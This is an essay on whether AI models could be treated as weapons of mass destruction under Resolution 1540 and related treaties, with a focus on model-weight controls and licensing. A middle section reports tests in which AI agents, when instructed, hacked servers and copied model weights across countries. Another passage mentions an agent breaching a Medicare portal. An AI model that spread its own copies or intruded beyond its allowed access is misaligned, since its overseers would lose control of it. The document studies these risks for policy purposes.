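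The breach did little harm, but OpenAI took 83 days to report it to the Australian authorities. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, which suggests that a company operating at this scale may not know for weeks what one of its agents has done. OpenAI emailed the authorities on 10 September, using an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

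### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Here the model would cause harm only indirectly, by advising a person who wants to make a weapon. One copy is enough for that, so the risk depends on how many people could succeed with its advice rather than on the number of copies.

The strongest published evidence comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute asked people without expert training to write laboratory protocols for recreating a virus, then checked in a laboratory whether the protocols were feasible. People with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI help can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

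A protocol is only one step in a biological attack. Suppose a would-be attacker had a one in 100,000 chance of carrying one out. If AI made the first step five times as likely to succeed and the other steps stayed just as hard, the chance would rise to one in 20,000. That is still small, but it applies to every person who tries, and AI may also help with the later steps.

Expertise appears to have mattered in past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had money and trained scientists. But when it sprayed anthrax over part of the city in 1993, it killed nobody because it had used a harmless strain. An AI model that could catch such mistakes would be dangerous, though it still couldn't supply equipment or hands-on experience. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI model made a mass-casualty attack possible.

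In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would help, but waiting for proof would be reckless when the danger is a contagious disease.

Safeguards of this kind are rare among specialised biological AI tools, such as those researchers use to design proteins. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises a large international assessment, reports that only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. It also reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these are fully open source. About one leading tool in seven is therefore risky and cannot be recalled.

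### Models that spread their own copies

A model that could break into computers and install itself there would no longer be limited by how much computing power it could rent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in.

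In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade ran more than 1,000 tests in which they instructed an AI agent to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working model on it. A test succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen's.

| Model | Weights copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
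|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused inconsistently, in 77 of 124 runs. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

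How widely such a model would spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. With a success rate of 19%, a copy needs more than five attempts on average to make another. If defenders usually stop it sooner, the population dies out. If every copy makes one new copy an hour and none are stopped, one copy becomes 4,096 after 12 hours. Each transfer in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

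The 4,096 copies would need 4,096 poorly protected machines with suitable chips, and few servers on the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think finding these machines is probably the main obstacle. In their tests, each target had one easy flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agent had the target's location. They did not test searching the internet for victims.

Self-replication tests have measured what AI models can do when instructed, not what they would do unprompted. In UK AISI's tests, success on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI reported no spontaneous attempts and stresses that the improvement has appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. No AI model is publicly known to have spread its weights across the internet against its owners' wishes.

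Malicious software has spread much faster without AI. In May 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It was tiny and ran on any vulnerable Windows machine, whereas a copy of a capable language model is enormous and needs expensive chips. But AI could make such attacks more flexible. WannaCry relied on one flaw, which a single patch closed, while the Qwen agent used a different flaw on each of its three targets.

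### Which part would be the weapon?

The 1948 definition asks about the characteristics of a weapon, so one first has to decide what the weapon is. Software offers at least three candidates:

| Candidate | Harm it can do | When an inspector could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file | None until someone runs it | At any time, if someone reveals where it is |
| One running copy | Usually small | While it runs |
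| The whole deployment | The total from all copies | Mostly after the attack has begun |

A single running copy is the worst unit for a rule to regulate, because a user can often split 100 hours of work by one copy into one hour of work by 100 copies and get much the same result. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and a rule that assessed each copy separately would never cover any of them.

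It makes the most sense to measure harm over the whole deployment, which includes the model file, computers, tools and instructions that one attacker uses together. People count the dead of Halabja in the same way, over the whole attack. But a deployment may exist for only a few hours, and the same computers may have been doing ordinary work the day before. States cannot declare or inspect a deployment that an attacker puts together on the morning of the attack.

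A model's weights file exists before any copies are run, and the law on biological weapons offers a precedent for treating that file as the weapon. A small culture of bacteria can multiply into a large stockpile, so it would make little sense to judge a biological weapon one bacterium at a time. The Biological Weapons Convention sets no minimum quantity and bans any culture that its owner cannot justify by a peaceful purpose. The law on WMD can therefore deal with something small that becomes dangerous by copying.

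The comparison with anthrax fails because few people have a good reason to keep it, while millions have a good reason to use an AI model. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) likewise describes digital technology in general as widely available and neither civilian nor military by nature. Under the general purpose criterion, the same weights would be a weapon if held for an attack and an ordinary product if held for bookkeeping, and an inspector could not tell which by examining the file. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal would not be a weapon, since its user wanted a report on medical spending.

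### Disruption without deaths

Cyber attacks mostly stop things from working. WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, but a later study found no measurable rise in deaths. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that tests blood for London hospitals, and one hospital trust concluded that the resulting delay in test results had contributed to a patient's death. These harms are serious, but far smaller than those of the 1988 chemical attack on Halabja, which killed thousands of people.

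Some definitions would include these models. A task force that advised the US Department of Homeland Security in 2006 preferred the term "weapons of mass effect", for weapons that can do grave destructive, psychological or economic damage. A model that shut down a country's banks for a week might well meet that definition, even if it killed no one.

The 1948 list offers some support for this view because it includes radiological weapons, which may do most of their damage through disruption, by making part of a city unusable. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chemicals that only incapacitate people temporarily. But both kinds of weapon act on human bodies or threaten to, and contamination can last for years, whereas engineers can often restore a computer network within days or weeks.

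A test based only on effect would also cover far too much, including ordinary companies' software update systems, which few people would put in the same legal category as nerve gas. These systems can have a mass effect even by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

It would be more reasonable to count deaths, including indirect ones. If a cyber attack cut off a large region's electricity for weeks in winter, thousands of people might die, and their deaths should count as much as deaths from an explosion. No known cyber attack has come close to this.

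### A pathogen and a hospital network

Suppose one attacker uses an AI model to make a deadly virus, another uses the same model to disable hundreds of hospitals, and each attack kills 5,000 people. Existing WMD law would treat the two attacks very differently.

If someone uses an AI model to help make a virus for an attack, the virus is a biological weapon under the 1972 convention, regardless of how its maker learned to produce it. The model is a source of help, like a textbook or a corrupt scientist. States already have rules about such help, including those in Resolution 1540 on non-State actors. These rules apply even if the model isn't classified as a WMD, although states may need to adapt them to cover a model that anyone can download.

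The attack on the hospitals involves no toxic or infectious agent and no nuclear or radioactive material, so none of the three WMD treaties covers it. Breaking into computers is still a crime in most countries, and the laws of war protect hospitals during armed conflict. According to Security Council Report, 72 states signed a new UN convention against cybercrime in October 2025, during the first two days it was open for signature. Only the 1948 clause on future weapons could make this attack a WMD case, and that would require counting the harm from all the copies together and treating indirect deaths as a "destructive effect".

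A cyber attack on a chemical plant is harder to classify. A gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. If an attacker used AI agents to cause such a leak on purpose, one could argue that the gas became a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, because the attacker intended it to kill. The plant's owner would still have held the chemical legally. A similar attack on a nuclear power station would not count as the use of a nuclear weapon, even if it released a lot of radiation, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only explosive devices.

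## What Resolution 1540 requires and what it already covers

The three WMD treaties bind only the states that join them. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-State actors. The resolution is the part of WMD law closest to the main worry about cheap drones and copyable models, which is that a small group could use them to kill many people.

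### The gap in the treaties

*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), a briefing paper for the think tank Chatham House, counted about 189 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 164 to the Chemical Weapons Convention and 151 to the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN had 191 members in 2004, so about 40 states had no duties under the Biological Weapons Convention. India, Pakistan and Israel were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

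The treaties also deal mainly with what governments do, although the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to pass laws that cover people and companies. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst judged that the treaties as a whole did too little about private activity, delivery systems and the materials used in weapons.

Two events made this gap look dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would use any weapon they could get. In February 2004, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea through businesses in several countries. A Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for the network said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared it.

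In a 2003 speech to the General Assembly, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would seek a resolution on non-State actors. The five permanent members then discussed an American draft among themselves for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

### What every state has to do

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members. Whatever the Council "decides" in such a resolution is an obligation, while whatever it "calls upon" states to do is only a request. The main paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) work as follows:

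1. States must not give any form of support to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
2. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-State actors to do these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.
3. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials.
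4. A committee of all fifteen Council members reports on how states carry out the resolution, and the Council calls upon each state to send it a first report within six months.
5. Nothing in the resolution changes the rights and duties of parties to the three treaties.
6. The Council calls upon states to draw up control lists, which name the items that need a licence, "when necessary".

The third paragraph requires four kinds of controls. If a public health laboratory keeps anthrax for research, the state must make sure that someone keeps a record of the stock and secures it in storage and transport (accounting), and that the laboratory has locks, guards or similar measures (physical protection). Customs officers and police must be able to detect smuggling and illegal brokering (border control). A company selling a culture abroad must face licensing rules, checks on the final user and penalties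 for violations (export control). These duties apply to a state's own facilities as well as private ones.

Only the resolution's third paragraph covers related materials. States must forbid private groups from owning a nerve-gas bomb, but they only have to control the chemicals and pumps that could help make one. If AI models counted as related materials, states would have to control them but would not have to ban them. The resolution also requires measures to be both "appropriate" and "effective", which gives each government a lot of discretion.

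### The three definitions

A footnote defines three terms, for the purpose of this resolution only:

- A **non-State actor** is any "individual or entity" that carries out activities covered by the resolution without a state's lawful authority.
- **Means of delivery** are "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that are "capable of delivering nuclear, chemical, or biological weapons" and are also "specially designed for such use".
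- **Related materials** are "materials, equipment and technology" that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists", and that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons or their means of delivery.

The term "non-State actor" is much wider than "terrorist". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that it includes an ordinary company that transports chemical weapons without government permission. The same company is not a non-State actor when it carries them to a destruction plant under a government contract, because the definition depends on the activity.

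Under Resolution 1540, a means of delivery must be unmanned, capable of delivering a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and specially designed for that use. A crop-dusting plane with a pilot therefore does not qualify. Earlier drafts referred to systems *intended* for such use, but the negotiators chose narrower wording, which protects ordinary trade in missiles and drones. Pakistan asked who would judge what a system was designed for, and the resolution does not specify this.

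Related materials include dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An item qualifies only if it could contribute to one of the weapons and either appears on a list or falls under a treaty or similar arrangement. Without the second condition, the term would cover ordinary items such as glass bottles and laptops. But the resolution does not identify the lists, and several of the best known come from small groups of exporting states. Pakistan insisted in 2004 that states outside these groups did not have to accept their lists. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Committee does not require any particular list, and each state may list the materials and technology it considers appropriate.

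### Fifteen states legislating for all

The Security Council normally responds to a particular war or crisis. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it set general rules for every country, which it had done only once before, in Resolution 1373 on terrorism, adopted just after the attacks of September 2001. India complained that the Council was taking over lawmaking for the international community and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Other governments would have preferred a treaty, which binds only the states that agree to it.

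The supporters replied that negotiating a treaty could take years and the danger was too urgent to wait. They could also point to an unusual open meeting on 22 April 2004, where more than 30 states outside the Council commented on the draft. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously six days later. Even Pakistan, then an elected member and one of the main critics, voted in favour.

Pakistan also feared that a Chapter VII resolution could serve as an excuse for using force. Britain answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. An early draft would have authorised states to stop suspect ships by force, but the drafters removed this provision at the request of China and others.

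The critics were mostly right about the procedure. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report that the open meeting led to very few changes and that the real negotiations took place in private, at first between only the United States and Britain. The argument from urgency was better, since Khan had just shown how much a private network could sell. Still, urgency justifies quick action more easily than permanent rules, and the resolution has no expiry date.

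Some states also objected that the Council was policing terrorists while its permanent members kept their own nuclear weapons. Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa were still making this argument in a Council debate in 2007. But few governments have refused to cooperate.

### Two decades of reports

The Council first set up the Committee for two years and has renewed it several times. The present mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The last renewal, Resolution 2663 of 2022, was contentious. Davenport (2023) reports in *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee* that Mexico had to drop an annex on the duties of the Committee's expert advisers to win Russia's support.

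By January 2023, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report. According to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), the total was still 185 in March 2026, more than 21 years after the deadline.

A state's report is weak evidence that it has secured anything. The Committee enters the information in a table for each country and marks an "X" where it considers that the state has taken a required step or cited a relevant law. The United Nations warns that an "X" does not necessarily mean full compliance. The Committee does not investigate violations or impose sanctions.

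Implementation is uneven, even in passing laws and filing reports. Six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter for the officials who carry out the resolution. Liberia last submitted a national report in 2013. Many Council members acknowledged at the annual briefing on 16 March 2026 that developing countries in particular lack capacity and technical help.

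The Committee has had trouble functioning. In 2025 its members failed to agree on a programme of work despite revising the draft six times. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat, told UNODA that the 2026 programme passed after a single draft because it deliberately avoided contentious subjects. The Council had still not appointed a chair by the March briefing, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled. The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia wants the Committee to direct them strictly.

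Discussion of new technology has mostly taken place outside the binding text. Resolution 2663 calls on states to take scientific advances into account when they carry out Resolution 1540. The UAE Mission to the UN pointed to the risk that non-State actors could misuse AI to acquire WMD. In September 2025, British academics and officials started a project on emerging technologies and Resolution 1540, according to UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*. Participants at a symposium in June 2026 discussed AI and autonomous systems.

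The Committee has to complete a review of the resolution by December 2027. Britain told the Council in March 2026 that this was a chance to make recommendations for strengthening it, according to the UK Government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026). Until the Council adopts new wording, the definitions of 2004 apply. They give these results for four kinds of system:

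| System | Must states forbid non-State actors to have it? | Must states control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone specially designed to spray a nerve agent | Yes | Yes |
| Swarm of drones with explosive charges | No | Only drones that are on a control list |
| General-purpose AI model | No | Only if it is on a control list |
| AI model that helps a group make a pathogen | No, but they must forbid the weapon and assistance in making it | Only if it is on a control list |

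### Spray drones and swarms

A drone built to spray a nerve agent meets all three conditions for a means of delivery, whether it flies itself or a pilot steers it by radio. A state must prohibit private groups from building such a drone even if they have no nerve agent yet.

An ordinary farm drone is also unmanned and can spray liquids, but it is not specially designed for chemical weapons. If a group rebuilt the tank and nozzles for a nerve agent, the drone would probably become a means of delivery, because Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read "specially designed" to include modified equipment. Even if the group used the drone unchanged, the resolution would cover possession and use of the nerve agent, because the agent is itself a chemical weapon.

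The farm drone may also be a related material. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states that coordinate their export controls, lists drones that can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight and can spray from a system holding more than 20 litres. Some farm drones carry 40 litres, so a state that follows this list must already control their export, although nearly all their buyers are farmers.

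A swarm carrying explosive charges, whatever its size, is not a means of delivery under Resolution 1540, because explosives are not nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Extending the resolution's restrictions to fully autonomous armed swarms, as Kallenborn recommends, would therefore require a new Security Council decision.

Some conventionally armed drones may still count as related materials. The missile regime also lists drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry. A Shahed flies much further and could in principle carry a chemical warhead. A state with such drones on its control list would have to guard them and license their export because of their range. This rule would not cover the small quadcopters in Russell's argument, even if one person could launch a million of them.

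In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini uses the Kargu-2 in Libya as an example of a weapon that the resolution does not cover, and describes its users as a non-State actor. That description is doubtful, because the drone seems to have belonged to forces loyal to the recognised government, and those forces could claim to act under a state's lawful authority. Nicolini is right that the resolution did not apply, but the simplest reason is that the Kargu-2 carries an ordinary explosive charge. The resolution would not have covered a remote-controlled drone with the same charge either.

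### Is an AI model a "means of delivery"?

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an AI system can be a means of delivery if it is autonomous and designed to deliver WMD. This is correct if "AI system" means a complete machine, such as the nerve-agent drone with its guidance software. But the footnote doesn't require autonomy, so the same drone would also qualify under remote control.

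A model by itself does not meet the resolution's definition of "means of delivery". A file of weights cannot carry a nerve agent, and the words "other unmanned systems" follow "missiles, rockets", which suggests things that fly or at least move. A general-purpose model would also fail the requirement of special design. Nicolini similarly describes AI as a technology that improves delivery systems without being one, which is the better reading of the term.

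Software written specifically to guide the nerve-agent drone is harder to classify. It could count as part of the delivery system, as a missile's guidance computer is part of the missile. If the software is separate from the drone, it fits better under "related materials", which include technology for making or using a means of delivery.

### Is it a "related material"?

Nicolini argues that AI does not fit this term either. States have always understood it to mean things such as toxins, chemical precursors and specialised equipment, and they have never applied the resolution to AI. Nicolini concludes that the resolution cannot cover AI without a substantial amendment.

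That conclusion is too strong, because the footnote lists "technology" alongside materials and equipment. In export control, the term normally includes information such as blueprints and manufacturing instructions, which a supplier can send by email. The Khan network kept many of its designs in electronic form. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, has also put certain software for machines that make DNA on its control list. Nicolini's own account of the resolution includes technological expertise relevant to WMD.

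The control lists matter more than whether a file is physical. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced AI models to its control list as technology. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and excluded published weights. In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

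Those weights met the first half of the definition while they were on the list. The second half requires that an item "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use one of the weapons. A model that helps novices write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus plausibly meets that test, though a weak chatbot probably does not. A government can therefore bring a capable model under the existing wording by listing it.

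No government has to do so, however. The paragraph on lists is only a request, and the Committee does not prescribe what the lists should contain. The same model could therefore count as a related material in one country but not in another. To that extent the duty is nearly circular, since a state must control only the technology it has already decided to control. The definition's reference to multilateral arrangements could make the rules more uniform, but only if the Australia Group or a similar body listed AI models. Even then, other states could deny that the list applied to them.

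Punzi sees a different gap, arguing that dual-use technology seems to be excluded because the resolution covers only items whose specific purpose is to spread WMD. That test applies to means of delivery, but related materials need only be on a list and usable for a weapon. The United Nations' explanation of the resolution also mentions dual-use materials. Both Punzi and Nicolini want the Council to extend the rules to AI, but civilian uses are not the reason the present text leaves models out.

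Nicolini's practical objection is stronger than the one based on the wording. Many existing controls depend on someone shipping an object. The delivery company DHL told UNODA in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and suppliers, including against sanctions lists. This screening could help catch a parcel of centrifuge parts, but sending model weights abroad doesn't require a courier. A state could still require a company to account for and protect the weights on its own servers, as the resolution requires for sensitive items. It could do much less about weights the company had already published.

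### When a group makes a pathogen with AI help

Suppose a group uses an AI model to make a virus for an attack. The virus is a biological weapon, so every state must forbid the group to make or possess it. The people who supplied the model may also be liable. A programmer who knowingly trained the model further for the group would be assisting it, which the resolution's second paragraph requires states to forbid. If a government laboratory knowingly gave the group access to a specialised model, the state itself would break the first paragraph.

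The resolution is less clear about a developer who published a general model and had never heard of the group. It does not specify what a helper must know, so the developer's liability depends on national law, which usually requires knowledge or intent to treat someone as an accomplice. A developer who ignored a specific warning would be easier to prosecute in some countries than in others.

An AI agent might also order the ingredients without anyone having asked for a weapon. The agent would probably not be an "individual or entity" in the footnote's sense, because legal systems do not treat software as a person. A prosecutor would have to find a human or a company that intended the result or knowingly helped, and there might be none. The controls on dangerous pathogens and laboratory equipment would still apply to the seller, who must follow the licensing rules whoever or whatever places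 the order.

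## What duties modelled on Resolution 1540 would require for AI

As written, Resolution 1540 leaves each government to decide whether AI models belong on its control list. A duty common to all states would need a new Security Council decision. Punzi and Nicolini both call for such a decision, but neither explains in much detail what a state would then have to do about model weights.

### The proposals

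Punzi wants the Council to extend the resolution explicitly to AI's effect on the development and spread of WMD, and to add guidelines for carrying out the new rules. It is unclear how much this would cover, since Punzi also treats generative AI itself as a potential WMD, partly because demagogues could use convincing fakes to undermine democracy. A duty on that basis would apply to almost every chatbot and image generator, while one limited to models that help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would be far narrower and closer to what the resolution already does.

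Nicolini offers the Security Council two options. It could amend Resolution 1540 to add AI, autonomous systems and "cyber-AI tools" to its definitions, require national laws on AI-enabled weapons, and have states report on private AI development that affects national security. Or it could adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies, which would also make states control access to cloud computing for training AI. Nicolini thinks an amendment would build on duties that states already understand but might extend the resolution too far. A separate resolution would fit the technology better but could take years to negotiate.

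The procedure for amending Resolution 1540 is nearly the same as for adopting a separate resolution on AI. The Security Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another one, so the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, could each veto either option. A separate resolution seems safer because it would not require reopening the existing duties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

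Either way, the Council would have to adapt the same duties. To see what each would involve, suppose a company trains a hypothetical AI model called Heron. Training takes 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations, which 100,000 high-end chips could complete in about 87 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and one copy runs on 16 chips. These sizes are plausible. In tests, Heron helps novices write feasible protocols for recreating a dangerous virus.

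### Defining the item

A definition based on the amount of computing used in training is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows this number before training starts. The January 2025 US control on model weights used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would have covered Heron. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

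Computing thresholds quickly become outdated. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design rather than more computing power. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a rival could match Heron with 10²⁶ operations after one year and with about 10²⁵ after three, far below the American threshold.

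The American rule's threshold could also rise. According to the National Law Review, the rule did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If another developer published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would no longer cover Heron. This makes some sense, because guarding a file achieves little when anyone can download something as good. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to whether two models are equally dangerous, and the published one might contain much less knowledge of biology.

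Modified versions of published models were mostly exempt too. Someone who trained an open model further came under the rule only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing. Specialised biological models also take much less computing to train than general ones, which is why President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for them, at 10²³ operations.

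A definition based on tested capability tracks the danger more closely. It could cover any model that makes novices several times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a listed virus. This would include a small biological model and exclude a large model that is bad at biology. But testing is slow and expensive, and it cannot begin until the weights exist. A result can also become outdated without any change to the model, because users find better prompts and connect it to better tools.

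A rule also has to specify whether it counts a model's total ability or only what the model adds to what people can already get. If testers compare Heron's users with people who have only the internet, the measured advantage will shrink once similar models are free to download, even though Heron will be as capable as before. The US government and Anthropic disagreed over a version of this question in June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do what had apparently alarmed the government.

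The third possibility is to define an item by its function as a weapon. States tried this for hacking tools in 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software designed to evade a computer's defences and then extract data or change how a program runs. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

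Even this indirect wording covered legitimate work. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences to share information about software flaws. The Wassenaar states exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. The United States, which has the largest software industry, therefore took more than eight years to turn one functional definition into a usable rule. Defining a general AI model by function would be harder, because the same model finds flaws for both attackers and defenders.

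A definition based on function works better for weapons. A rule could cover any set of more than, say, 100 armed drones that select their own targets and that one person can launch. An owner could try to avoid the rule by keeping several sets of 99, so the limit should apply to everything one owner holds, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne cap applies to a state's total holdings of the most dangerous chemicals. The weakness of this definition is that a software update could turn 10,000 piloted drones into autonomous ones overnight.

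A workable entry for AI models would probably combine a computing threshold with a capability test. Developers would have to have any model above the threshold tested, with a much lower threshold for biological models, and the test results would determine which models the duties cover. Someone would have to revise the thresholds at least once a year, which the Security Council is badly suited to do. A technical body could maintain the list, much as the Australia Group does for biological equipment.

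### Licences for AI companies

An AI company without a state's authorisation is a non-State actor under Resolution 1540. If the Council simply added AI models to the list of weapons, Heron's developer would be in the same legal position as a private company that makes nerve gas. States would then have to authorise some companies, in effect licensing them, to avoid outlawing the whole industry.

Classing models as related materials would avoid a ban, but controls would do little to keep weights away from terrorists unless they distinguished authorised holders from others. Some form of licence is likely under either classification.

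Nuclear energy offers a precedent, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines in its study of how American law could restrict dangerous AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government kept a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. Since Congress replaced the act in 1954, private companies have been able to build and run reactors under federal licences. A statute authorises those licences, and Mark and Scher argue that authority over AI research would also have to come from Congress.

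The United States has moved towards licensing AI without such a statute. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order under which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's two models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the administration had moved to impose the mandatory licensing that the order disclaimed. By October the government had still not published its framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

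If a state does not disclose its criteria, companies cannot comply with them and other states cannot copy them. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

A licence for Heron could require:

- permission before training begins, when the developer books the 100,000 chips;
- tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, before anyone outside the company gets access;
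- a minimum level of security for the weights;
- identity checks for customers who want the riskiest abilities;
- a report within a day or so if anyone steals the weights.

Most states have no company that could train such a model. They could fulfil this duty with a short law that forbids anyone to train or hold covered weights without a licence, and issue no licences. They would still need the law, because otherwise a company could move there to avoid rules elsewhere. States would also need to decide whether to recognise one another's licences, since a developer may want to run its model in data centres in a dozen countries.

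Publication is hard to reconcile with this system because a developer that puts Heron's weights on the internet transfers them to everyone, including people who could never get a licence. States would have to refuse permission to publish models above the capability threshold. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for a ban on models that fail a safety review, and quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread worldwide within minutes. Peng's point is a good reason to review a model before publication. It also means that a ban adopted by only some countries would have little effect, since people everywhere could download models published in the others.

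### Accounting for weights

The duty to account for sensitive items works well for nuclear material because inspectors can weigh it. For each period, a plant operator calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 85, either five kilograms are missing or somebody measured badly. Inspectors can judge the gap against a threshold of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form, the amount at which the International Atomic Energy Agency considers that it can no longer rule out a bomb.

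The formula cannot detect the theft of weights. If a thief copies the only file Heron's developer has, the developer still has one file and the balance is zero. Counting authorised copies helps in deciding which computers to guard, but it cannot reveal unauthorised copies. The nearest substitute is a log of every person and program that opens the file and of how much data leaves the building. It can reveal a theft in progress, but a skilled thief may alter it.

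Inspectors would also struggle to confirm what a file can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with one that inspectors faced under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable physical measurement for AI. Methods for reading a model's internal workings are too immature to give results that all experts would accept.

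Investigators can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file, to confirm that a file found on a suspect's server is identical to Heron. But changing a single number in the file changes the checksum. Investigators would then have to compare the two sets of weights directly, which could reveal a lightly altered copy but would require the developer's cooperation.

Security therefore has to carry most of the weight that accounting carries for uranium. The best-known standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security according to the attacker that each should stop:

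| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

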